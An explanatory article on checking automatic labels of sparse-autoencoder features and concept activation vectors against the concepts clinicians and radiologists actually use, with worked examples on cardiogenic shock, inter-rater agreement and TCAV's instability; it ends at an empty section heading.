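# Checking automatic labels of AI model features against the concepts practitioners use

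## Features, labels and working concepts

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. In much of this work, researchers now split the model's internal activity into many separate components, called features, and have a language model write a short name for each one, because there are far too many to name by hand. The names often come from the vocabulary of a profession. A feature in a hospital model may be named "cardiogenic shock" (when a failing heart leaves the organs short of blood), and one in a pathology model "cribriform gland" (a sieve-like pattern in tumor tissue). However, a cardiologist or pathologist might not recognize their own category in the feature that carries its name.

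The cardiogenic shock label comes from *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted a dictionary of 1,280 features from models that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care records, and had a language model label the features. Four experienced clinicians then rated a sample of thirty labels. They gave low marks to "Cardiogenic Shock", among others, because the variables behind the feature could not distinguish cardiogenic shock from other kinds. The feature was still plausibly related to shock.

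### From activity to features

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, then turns that list into a new one at each layer until it produces an output. The list at each layer is the model's activity vector there, and each position in the list is a neuron.

Noting what makes each neuron in a model respond is mostly not enough to find out what the model represents, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to a single coherent thing monosemantic. Single dimensions of patient-data models also typically mix unrelated clinical concepts, according to *Glyph* (2026), which presents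 an interpretability system for clinical data.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model may have many more things to represent than it has neurons, but most of them are absent from any given input. It can therefore represent each one with its own combination of neurons, and these combinations can overlap because those that share neurons will seldom be active at the same time.

Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation in which polysemanticity lowers the loss (the penalty that training reduces) without any superposition. The model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each of which calls for a different prediction. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A correctly and splits its prediction evenly among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A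 and B, the model always splits its prediction between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the neuron with two unrelated meanings.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activity vectors of the first one, in the hope of pulling the overlapping combinations apart. It has two halves. The encoder converts an activity vector x into a longer list of feature activations f₁ to fₙ, and the decoder uses those activations as weights to rebuild x from a dictionary of n fixed directions d₁ to dₙ:

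f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The loss has two terms. The first measures how far the rebuilt vector x̂ is from the original, and the second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of activation, which pushes most activations to zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) used TopK to turn vectors of 384 numbers from a small model of hospital records into 3,072 features, of which 16 are active on any input.

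A toy version fits in three neurons and four dictionary entries. (SAEs normally scale each direction to length one; whole numbers are easier to follow.)

| Dictionary entry | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: warfarin prescription | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C: broken wrist | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| D: penicillin allergy | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 both go up for low blood pressure, but neuron 1 also goes up for warfarin, a blood thinner, and neuron 2 also goes up for broken wrists. No neuron responds to only one concept. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure at strength 2, so that the activity vector is (2, 2, 2). The encoder scores each entry by multiplying it by this vector position by position, adding the products and dividing by three. Entry A scores 2, and the other three each score −⅔, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder then multiplies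 entry A by 2 and recovers (2, 2, 2) exactly.

The penalty on activation matters because this solution is not the only one. Activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 also rebuild (2, 2, 2) perfectly, and would describe a patient who has all four conditions. Their penalty is 6λ, compared with 2λ for the solution with a single active entry, so training favors the single-entry solution.

The encoder is less accurate when two entries are present. Low blood pressure at strength 2 plus warfarin at strength 1 gives (3, 1, 1), and the encoder returns about 1.67 and 0.33 instead of 2 and 1. Anyone who counted the warfarin feature as firing only above 0.5 would miss the prescription. The method assumes that few entries are present at a time.

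An SAE trains only on numbers, so somebody has to supply the words in the left-hand column afterwards. The dictionary can also vary between training runs, even for the same model. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained their SAE from three different random starting points, only 21% of the features at the layer they studied most closely appeared every time. They advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

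### Starting from the concept or from the feature

An older method starts with a named concept. A researcher collects inputs that show the concept, such as records of patients in cardiogenic shock, and inputs that don't, then looks for a direction in the model's activity that separates the two groups. That direction is a concept activation vector (CAV). An SAE's features, by contrast, have no names after training. A language model, the labeler, proposes a name for each feature after comparing inputs that activate it strongly with inputs that don't.

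Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the two starting points suit different jobs. They define a feature as a number and a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have, described in plain language. They call a feature interpretable if its values track whether one concept is present. They concede that SAEs have often done worse than simpler tools when the concept is already known. In one evaluation they review, which used 113 yes-or-no tasks on text (such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player), classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's raw activity. They think SAEs are worth using when nobody knows beforehand which concepts to look for.

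For checking labels against professional usage, the bigger difference between a concept activation vector (CAV) and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is when the practitioner's concept comes in. With a CAV, the choice of examples defines the concept at the start. The risk is that the model has no direction for that concept, or that the direction tracks something that merely occurs alongside it. An SAE finds directions in the model's own activity, and a language model labels them afterwards. That language model was trained on a lot of medical text and will tend to choose a familiar diagnosis, as seems to have happened with the label "Cardiogenic Shock".

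### What practitioners mean by a word

A dictionary would correctly define cardiogenic shock as a failure of the heart to pump enough blood to the tissues, but nobody could run a ward using that definition alone. Clinicians use a working concept: a category together with the cues they go by, the boundaries they draw, the exceptions they allow and the action the category prompts.

The cues are varied, and no single one is decisive. *Timing of inotropic support is associated with mortality* covers 138 patients with cardiogenic shock from heart failure, of whom 67% had low blood pressure and 63% had raised lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. About 27% had cool hands and feet, a standard bedside sign. Clinicians had timed capillary refill (how fast color returns to a pressed fingertip) in only 19%, so a model that works from the chart would not have had that cue for most patients.

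Cardiogenic shock has more than one definition in official use. *Short-Term Percutaneous Mechanical Circulatory Support in Acute Coronary Syndrome with Cardiogenic Shock* gives two from the same consensus group. The definition for clinical practice requires a heart disorder with evidence of sustained poor blood supply to the tissues. The definition for trials also requires a systolic blood pressure below 90 for at least thirty minutes, or treatment to keep it at 90 or above. A patient with poor circulation and an untreated pressure of 100 can therefore meet only the clinical definition. *Learning from cardiogenic shock deaths* includes such patients, comparing people who died of cardiogenic shock with normal blood pressure to those who died of it with low blood pressure.

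Clinicians also use different definitions, sometimes from one case to the next. *National Practice Patterns of VA ECMO and Left Ventricular Mechanical Unloading*, a survey about a form of mechanical life support, asked 78 respondents which criteria they use. About 45% answered that their criteria vary by case, and 24% used those of a 1999 trial. *Beyond Blood Pressure*, a review of the measurements involved, warns against treating the published cutoffs as rigid thresholds. There is also overlap with neighboring categories such as distributive shock, in which the blood vessels lose their tone, often because of an infection. *Mixed shock* reports that roughly 17% of shock patients in cardiac intensive care meet the criteria for a mixed form.

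According to *Rapid Treatment of Acute Decompensated Heart Failure with Cardiogenic Shock*, stage C in the staging system that many hospitals use is the point at which fluids are no longer enough and the patient needs drugs that support the heart or blood pressure, or a mechanical pump. The boundary matters to the people who draw it largely because it changes the treatment. A label that lumps two conditions together does much more harm if the two get different treatments.

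Medical education researchers call this kind of knowledge a script. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* describes illness scripts, which link the circumstances that make a disease likely, the mechanism that goes wrong, and the signs that follow. *Management reasoning scripts* describes a counterpart for treatment, which connects the options and tasks in a sensible order. Clinicians develop scripts from their own patients, so scripts differ from person to person. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical feature that fires on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician names "myocardial infarction" and another names "unstable angina". Cardiologists distinguish those diagnoses by whether troponin, a marker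 of heart muscle damage, has risen, so a mention of the test alone does not show which name is right.

### Four claims in one label

Someone who writes "this feature is cardiogenic shock" may be making any of four claims.

1. Prediction: the label tells you when the feature fires.
2. Single meaning: the feature responds to one coherent thing.
3. Boundary: that thing begins and ends where practitioners say cardiogenic shock begins and ends.
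4. Dependence: the model's output depends on the feature.

A label can accurately predict when a feature fires even if the feature has more than one meaning. Suppose a cardiac intensive care unit has 200 patients, and its doctors would diagnose cardiogenic shock in 50 of them. A feature labeled "cardiogenic shock" fires on 46 of those 50 and also on four stable patients who take insulin. The label is right about 92% of the firings, so a scorer (a language model that tests whether the label predicts the firing) would give it a high mark, even though the feature also fires for something other than shock.

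Suppose instead that the feature fires on every patient in shock from any cause, which adds six patients with severe infections to the 50. The feature now responds to one thing, shock, but it doesn't distinguish the 50 from the six as the doctors do. The label still fits 89% of the firings because infection causes little of the shock on this ward. In a general intensive care unit where most shock came from infection, the same label would be wrong most of the time.

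A feature can also match the doctors' concept exactly even though the model's output doesn't depend on it. Suppose the feature fires on exactly the 50 patients the doctors would pick. When a researcher sets it to zero (ablation), the predicted risk of death doesn't change for any of them, because later layers get the same information from the features for lactate and blood pressure.

Yeo and colleagues report a feature labeled "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" whose three main variables are two measures of blood acidity and an intermediate-acting insulin. They leave open whether the insulin is included because diabetic patients arrive with worse acidosis or because of an accident of the data.

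A label's accuracy can also vary with how strongly the feature fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the text on which Bricken and colleagues trained their language model, but 81% of the text on which one of their features is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. Looking only at the strongest examples therefore makes the feature seem more specific to Arabic script than it is.

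Punctuation provides an example outside medicine of a feature that has a single meaning but doesn't match a concept's boundary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that fires only on apostrophes but not on all of them; other features cover the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The label "apostrophe" correctly describes what activates the feature but doesn't show that it misses some apostrophes. Evaluations seldom measure how closely a feature's boundary matches a concept's. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing tests of SAEs for images rely largely on indirect metrics or manual inspection of examples.

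Showing that a model depends on a feature requires an intervention, because a correlation with the outcome is not enough. Yeo and colleagues found that 385 of the 479 concepts they tested were associated with mortality, which is unsurprising because the dictionary was built from sick people's laboratory values. Their ablation provides better evidence. Removing the 26 features ranked most important shifted the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 when 26 features were removed in random order. This is evidence about the group, not about any single label in it. Sainsbury and colleagues tested a narrower set of features, those that fire on high readings of INR, a measure of slow clotting that warfarin raises. In three of four experiments, ablating or damping these features affected the model's simulated link between warfarin and INR more than doing the same to random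 features, but in all four the effect was within the range that random features produced. Each experiment used only ten to twenty random sets, so the result neither establishes nor refutes dependence.

Even a feature that affects the output may not affect it consistently. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many different contexts and compared the resulting changes in a language model's output. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. The output can also depend on a feature when the other three claims are false, so a feature with entirely the wrong name can still drive a prediction.

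## Writing down the practitioners' concept and how far they agree on it

Checking whether the label "cardiogenic shock" is right requires a definition of cardiogenic shock that exists before anyone looks at the features. Suppose a feature fires on patients who have low blood pressure, high lactate and an infusion of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. A reader who has just seen the label "cardiogenic shock" will correctly notice that all three fit it, but so will a reader who has just seen "septic shock" (shock from infection), because all three occur in most kinds of shock.

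The size of the dictionary makes this worse. Suppose a team counts a feature as a match if it agrees with the concept above some threshold, and an unrelated feature has a 1% chance of passing. In a dictionary of 1,280 features, the size that Yeo and colleagues used, about 13 unrelated features would pass by accident. If the team could choose among five definitions after seeing the results, and each gave independent results, about 63 would pass under at least one. Real definitions overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but a team that commits to one definition beforehand avoids it.

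### Where a definition can come from

The quickest source of a written concept is an ontology, a coded vocabulary such as SNOMED CT that gives each clinical term a number and a place in a hierarchy. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, used twelve terms for REVEAL-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, matching terms to codes and adding short operational definitions. Some definitions are precise, such as the one that sets a lung nodule at up to 3 cm and calls anything larger a lung mass. Others are hard to apply. The definition of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, requires the heart to be more than half as wide as the chest on an X-ray whose beam passes from back to front. The benchmark's images include 27 such views and 184 with the beam going the other way, which makes the heart look larger, so a reader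 could not use the definition as written for most of the images.

Severity scores are also easy to obtain, but they measure how ill a patient is, not why. SOFA, a common intensive care score, adds up points for six organ systems, so a patient with failing kidneys can have the same total as one with a failing heart.

Written criteria are closer to what practitioners do, but the survey in which 45% of respondents varied their criteria by case suggests that such criteria leave out a lot of judgment. They can also change when somebody turns them into instructions. Wei and colleagues define airspace opacity as a whitening of the lung on the image, caused by fluid, pus, blood or cells filling the air sacs. But their instructions to the language model that assigned the labels gave atelectasis as an example. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, which the definition doesn't cover.

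Annotated cases show where experts draw a concept's boundary without requiring them to put it into words. They don't show the experts' reasons, and they depend on what the experts could see. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two radiologists label 650 chest X-rays without the written reports, and the 650 reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of the 165 images whose final label was positive for atelectasis, 123 had a report that the annotator did not mark as positive. For consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), 93 of the 148 positive reports belonged to images without a positive label. The radiologist who reviewed the disagreements attributed many of them to the image annotators not having the clinical history, which doctors who write reports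 use to decide whether a vague opacity is consolidation.

Interviews about real decisions recover some of the reasons. In the critical decision method, an interviewer takes an expert back through a real, non-routine incident and asks about the decisions in it. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, a short account by one of the developers, traces the method to a 1988 project with fireground commanders for the U.S. Army Research Institute. According to *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989), the interviewer asks how the expert tells similar situations apart, how typical the case was and which cues were critical. With a cardiologist, an interviewer might ask "What did you think it was before the ultrasound?" or "What would have made you give fluids instead?"

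*Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* identified 41 cues from such interviews with thirty experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria, and sorted them into five types. One type, emotive cues, would probably not appear in any data that a model receives. The method is biased toward unusual incidents, because interviewers ask about those, and it relies on the expert's memory of them. It is best used to find the cues and near misses that the written criteria leave out, which the team can then check on ordinary cases.

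### Two worked definitions

A definition can be compared with a feature only if it lists the cues that count toward the concept, the similar cases that don't count, and the data fields where each would appear. The table gives two such definitions. The one for cardiogenic shock is a draft for a panel of cardiologists to correct. The other is for an unstable approach, the aviation term for when an aircraft nears the runway without being properly set up to land. Its limits follow widely used criteria from the Flight Safety Foundation.

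| | Cardiogenic shock | Unstable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Core meaning | The heart pumps too little blood for the tissues | The aircraft is outside landing limits below a set height |
| Positive cues | Systolic pressure below 90 for thirty minutes, or treatment to keep it up; lactate above 2; little urine; cool hands and feet; weak pumping on ultrasound; high pressure in the veins that fill the heart | Speed below the reference landing speed or more than 20 knots above it; descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute; landing gear or flaps not set; aircraft off the correct path |
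| Near misses | Septic shock, often with wide blood vessels and a normal or high output from the heart; blood loss, with low filling pressure; heart failure with low blood pressure but adequate circulation | The same speed or descent rate at a greater height; a steep approach that the crew planned and briefed |
| Data fields | Blood pressure, lactate, urine output, drug infusions, ultrasound report, catheter measurements | Height, airspeed, descent rate, gear and flap positions, guidance signals, weather |

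The most useful examples for defining a concept are near misses, which resemble it but fall outside it. A feature that fires on low blood pressure, high lactate and norepinephrine might seem to represent cardiogenic shock, but all three also occur in septic shock. Telling the two apart requires evidence such as an ultrasound or a measurement of the heart's output. If the model's data contains neither this evidence nor a proxy for it, no feature can reliably distinguish them, and "shock" is a better label than "cardiogenic shock". The clinicians who rated the labels of Yeo and colleagues raised much the same objection.

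Whether an approach is unstable also depends on context, even though the cues are numbers. An aircraft must usually be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and by 500 feet in clear weather. One that is too fast at 800 feet is therefore unstable in cloud but not yet in clear weather, so a model without weather data can't apply the rule. Flight recorders also don't log whether the crew briefed a steep approach. A team can compute most of the rest directly from the recordings and needs experts mainly for the exceptions, whereas for cardiogenic shock it needs them for nearly every borderline patient.

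### Measuring agreement

Once the definition is written down, several experts should apply it to the same cases without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, the concept is too imprecise for anyone to show that a feature matches it closely.

The share of cases on which two experts agree is a poor measure by itself, because they would agree on some cases by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

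κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert gave the same number of yes answers but placed them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose two cardiologists judge whether each of 100 patients has cardiogenic shock. Both say "yes" for 20 patients and both say "no" for 60. Each says "yes" for 10 patients for whom the other says "no". They agree on 80 patients, so pₒ is 0.80. Each says "yes" 30% of the time, so by chance both would say "yes" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and "no" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. That makes pₑ 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

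Now suppose the condition is rarer, so that both say "yes" for only 5 patients and "no" for 75, and they still disagree about 20. Raw agreement is again 80%, but pₑ rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to about 0.22. Kappa values for a common finding and a rare one are therefore hard to compare.

### How much radiologists disagree

Some of the best evidence on expert agreement comes from chest X-rays. To make REVEAL-CXR, Wei and colleagues had one language model extract findings from written radiology reports and another assign them to twelve terms. Seventeen heart and lung radiologists from ten institutions then reviewed 1,000 cases. Three radiologists judged each case using the image and the suggested labels, without seeing the report. In 619 cases, the majority disagreed with the suggested labels.

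That figure is not an error rate for feature labels, because language models drew these labels from reports, not from a model's internal features. It also overstates how often the labels were badly wrong. The radiologists could answer "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", but they didn't use the last two consistently, so the researchers counted both as disagreement. In the 700 cases with at least two suggested labels, one doubtful label was enough to rule out "Agree All".

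The radiologists also disagreed with each other. Kappa was above 0.7 for most findings but only 0.484 for airspace opacity. Gwet's AC1, a related measure that prevalence distorts less, was similar at 0.501, so the low kappa is not a side effect of how common airspace opacity was (about 85% of cases). The mismatch over atelectasis between the definition and the labeling instructions may have contributed to this disagreement, although the researchers did not test this. For swollen lymph nodes, which appeared in about 1% of cases, the two measures differed widely, with a kappa of 0.634 and an AC1 of 0.984.

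Even 0.484 probably overstates the agreement. The researchers compared each radiologist with the majority vote, which included that radiologist's own answer. If three people answered by tossing coins, each would match the majority three times out of four on average. That gives a kappa of 0.5, when chance agreement should give 0. The radiologists had also all seen the same suggested labels, which may have made their answers more alike.

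Fytas and colleagues measured agreement between two radiologists, using a version of kappa that treats "uncertain" as halfway between "negative" and "positive". When the radiologists labeled images, kappa ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). When they labeled written reports, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. They agreed almost perfectly on which reports described consolidation, but kappa between the report labels and the settled image labels for consolidation was only about 0.22. Radiologists' agreement on what a report says is therefore weak evidence that they agree on what the patient has.

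The choice between image labels and report labels also affected which models looked best. For atelectasis, Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of models fine-tuned on X-rays against each set of labels, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of about 0.21). A search for the feature that best matches "atelectasis" could easily pick a different feature for each set of labels.

Experts sometimes disagree with a dataset's labels because the labels are wrong. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two large public datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, whose labels are extracted from radiology reports by software. Each radiologist accepted between 49% and 59% of the labels in each dataset. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one accepted 35% and the other 15%. Most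 of the original reports for the disputed images supported the radiologists. The software had often misread a negation, for example by labelling an image as pneumonia when the report said there was none. The percentages for individual findings are rough because each is based on twenty images, but the source of the errors is clear enough. A team that uses such a dataset to check features should have experts relabel a sample first.

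### The limit that disagreement sets

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how disagreement affects accuracy scores. They assume an expert picks the majority's answer as often as the panel members did. If three of five panel members say "yes", a sixth expert has a 60% chance of also saying "yes", so the expert's expected accuracy on such cases is 60%. The chance of that expert matching the majority on at least 80 out of 100 such cases is about 1 in 60,000.

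They checked this on 500 CheXpert X-rays that five radiologists had labeled, with three other radiologists as the newcomers. The newcomers matched the panel's majority label 63% of the time when the panel had split three to two and 95% of the time when it was unanimous.

A feature could score higher than an individual expert, since it might respond to the evidence more consistently. But it couldn't reliably predict a vote that would change with different voters. If each expert has a 60% chance of saying "yes" about a patient, a new panel of five will have a "yes" majority only about 68% of the time, so no feature can be expected to match a new panel on such patients more often than that.

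When a condition is rare, even an expert can have low precision, the share of positive answers that are correct. Suppose the majority of experts judge that 10 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and one expert agrees with the majority 90% of the time. That expert finds 9 of the 10 but also says "yes" to 99 of the other 990, so only 8% of the "yes" answers are correct. Before rejecting a feature for low precision on a rare diagnosis, a team should find out what precision an expert would have on the same cases.

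Disagreement among panel members can also hide a real difference in quality. When asked whether an X-ray showed a medical device such as a tube or pacemaker, Google's Gemini 3 matched the majority on 62% of the images that split the panel, compared with 67% for the three newcomers. On the images where the panel was unanimous, Gemini 3 scored 72% and the newcomers 98%. A team that tested only on the disputed images would have thought the model was nearly as good as a radiologist.

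### Keeping the votes

The usual way to deal with disagreement is to combine the answers into one, and the rule for combining them can change which cases count as examples of the concept. Fytas and colleagues applied several rules to the same two annotators' answers and compared the results with the senior radiologist's decisions. For atelectasis, counting an image as positive if either annotator said so gave a kappa of about 0.90, while requiring both to say so gave 0.21. Elangovan and colleagues recommend treating a senior colleague's decision as one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently.

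Dropping the disputed cases is no better for this purpose. Wei and colleagues kept only the 381 cases in which at least two radiologists chose "Agree All", and drew their final 200 from those. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs dependable answers, but checking whether a feature's boundary matches the radiologists' requires the cases they left out.

It is better to store the fraction of experts who said "yes" and report the match separately for each fraction. Suppose five cardiologists vote on whether each patient has cardiogenic shock. Feature A fires on 95% of the patients with five votes for shock, 60% of those with three, 40% of those with two and 5% of those with none. For the same groups, feature B fires on 95%, 95%, 90% and 5%. Anyone who looked only at patients with a majority for shock would prefer B. Across all the patients, however, A fires less often as fewer cardiologists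 vote for shock, whereas B fires on 90% of the patients with two votes, even though most of the cardiologists voted against shock for them. Researchers have also trained models directly on pathologists' vote fractions.

The fraction of five experts who say "yes" is a rough estimate of the share of all experts who would. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, so the comparison needs many patients at each level. More experts per case would help, but expert time is usually what the project has least of.

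The fraction alone also can't show why the experts disagreed. Suppose three of the five cardiologists diagnose cardiogenic shock in patients with poor circulation and normal blood pressure, and two never do. Every such patient then gets three votes out of five, just as a truly ambiguous patient might, even though each doctor is consistent. The doctors are using one name for two concepts, and the remedy is to write two definitions and compare the feature with each. The team can discover this only if it has recorded which doctor gave which answer.

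## Testing a concept with a concept activation vector

Researchers can use cases that experts have already judged to look for the experts' concept inside a model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) for this purpose, along with a test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV measures how often a small step along the CAV would raise the model's output for a given class. For example, a cardiologist could test whether moving a patient's activity vector toward "cardiogenic shock" raises a model's predicted risk of death in hospital.

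### From examples to a score

The researcher collects positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which are often a random sample of the data. She runs them all through the model, records each example's activity vector x at one layer, and trains a linear classifier on these vectors to tell the two groups apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing toward the positive examples.

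Let h(x) be the score that the rest of the model gives the class when the activity at this layer is x. The model's sensitivity to the concept on that input is the rate at which h changes along v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(x + εv) − h(x)] / ε = ∇h(x) · v

The gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast the class score rises as each number in x rises, and the dot product adds up those rates in the proportions that v gives. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in the class for which the result is positive:

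TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, whose average activity is (5, 4) for patients with cardiogenic shock and (1, 1) for a random sample of other patients. If both groups scatter equally in every direction, the CAV points from the second average to the first, along (4, 3). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The table shows v applied to four patients who died.

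| Patient | Gradient of the risk score | S with v = (0.8, 0.6) | S with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |

With the first vector, three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The last column uses a vector tilted by about 16 degrees, which a different sample of negative examples could easily produce. Patient 4's value changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, and the score rises to 1. The score depends only on the signs of the values, so patient 4's small value now adds as much to it as patient 1's large one.

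### Ruling out chance

Any two groups of inputs produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new random set of negatives each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the average score of vectors trained only on random examples as the baseline. This is the score that the layer and class would produce without a concept, and it may not be exactly 0.5.

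The t-test is easy to pass. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5. This is highly significant, even though the concept raises the output for barely more than half of the inputs. All 500 runs also use the same positive examples. If these all came from a cardiac unit, every vector would point partly toward "treated in the cardiac unit", and the test would not reveal it.

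More negative examples make the vector more stable, but they don't always stabilize the score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that under mild conditions the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this largely to borderline inputs like patient 4, for which even a small error in the vector can flip the sign of S(x). They recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. *α-TCAV* (2026) also traces the instability to the all-or-nothing count, but warns that averaging takes more computation and produces underconfident scores. Reporting the spread of S(x) alongside the score would at least show how many inputs are borderline.

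In some layers the score can only be 0 or 1. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out that in two common types of image classifier, only averaging and a linear step follow the last layers. The gradient at those layers is the same for every image, so S(x) is positive for all of them or for none. When they ran TCAV from the software library Captum with its default settings, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. A score of 1 at such a layer means only that the vector and the gradient are less than 90 degrees apart, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.

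### The retinopathy model

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on a model that uses photographs of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The grades run from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment, and the researchers tested how sensitive the model was to these signs.

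At level 4, the scores matched the doctors' criteria. They were high for the signs that matter at that level and low for one that has no diagnostic value. At level 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as it should be, but also for a sign abbreviated HMA, which is more typical of level 2. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The one doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

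Her reading may be right, but the scores don't establish it. A high score for HMA at level 1 means that a step toward HMA raises the model's output for level 1. For HMA to explain why the model chooses level 2 instead, the same step would have to raise the output for level 2 by more, and the scores count only the signs of these changes without measuring their size.

The vector itself could also be the problem. HMA usually stands for hemorrhages and microaneurysms, so its examples may include many eyes with microaneurysms, which are valid evidence for level 1. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by using relative CAVs, whose negative examples show the other signs instead of being chosen at random, but the risk remains if most eyes with HMA also have microaneurysms.

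Examining the model's mistakes without using the vector can help distinguish a model error from a badly captured concept. Suppose doctors mark which level 1 photographs show HMA, and the model grades 40% of those too high, compared with 10% of the rest. Its errors are then associated with HMA itself, regardless of what the vector captured. If the rate is 25% in both groups, a badly captured concept is the more likely explanation. The comparison shows only a correlation, since eyes with HMA may differ in other ways.

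Another way to check a vector is to sort new inputs by how closely the model's activity on them matches the vector, then show an expert the top matches. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the example photographs. If the top photographs for HMA showed only microaneurysms, an eye doctor would know the vector was wrong before drawing any conclusion about the model.

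### Classifiers with a known answer

A team can also check TCAV on classifiers for which the right answer is known. Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to detect a single sign from the seven-point checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma, then tested whether TCAV ranked that sign highest. They paired images that differed in the target sign but matched in the other six, so that the other signs wouldn't reveal the answer. TCAV identified the right sign for 11 of 16 classifiers. It failed on all four that used a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model. Captum's version of TCAV, with default settings, failed on all three classifiers it was tried on.

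An alternative method found the right sign in all 16. A generative model drew the same lesion with more or less of a sign, and the researchers measured the change in the classifier's output. The generator and the classifiers had learned from the same labels, which could have made the test too easy, but a second set of labels gave the same result for the three signs it could test. TCAV results were also hard to reproduce. The average correlation between concept rankings was only 0.32 for classifiers with the same design but different random starting points.

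An earlier version of the experiment shows how TCAV can confirm the wrong name. The researchers trained a classifier to separate images with high labels for blue-whitish veil, a hazy patch over a lesion, from images with low ones. Another model had assigned these labels, and only 41 of 33,126 images had a value of 0.5 or more. The "high" and "low" groups therefore differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. TCAV still identified veil as the classifier's target, because its positive examples came from the same labels and had the same excess of blood vessels. A team that takes its concept examples from the labels used to train the model risks the same circular result. Separate labels from experts would help, though no dermatologist took part in this study.

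### Choosing the negative examples

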